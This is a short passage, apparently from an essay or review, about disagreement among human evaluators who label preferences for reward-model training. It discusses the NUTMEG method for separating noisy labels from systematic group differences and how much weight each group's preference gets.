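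Liu and colleagues' repeated comparisons avoid part of the problem, because an evaluator who always wants the chemistry passes the test. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead uses information about evaluators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, its model recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods of combining labels. But it needs background information that matches the real divisions between evaluators, and an interest in the chemistry of bread may not follow any recorded trait. Even if the labels preserve both preferences, developers who train one reward model on all of them still have to decide how much each group's preference should count.
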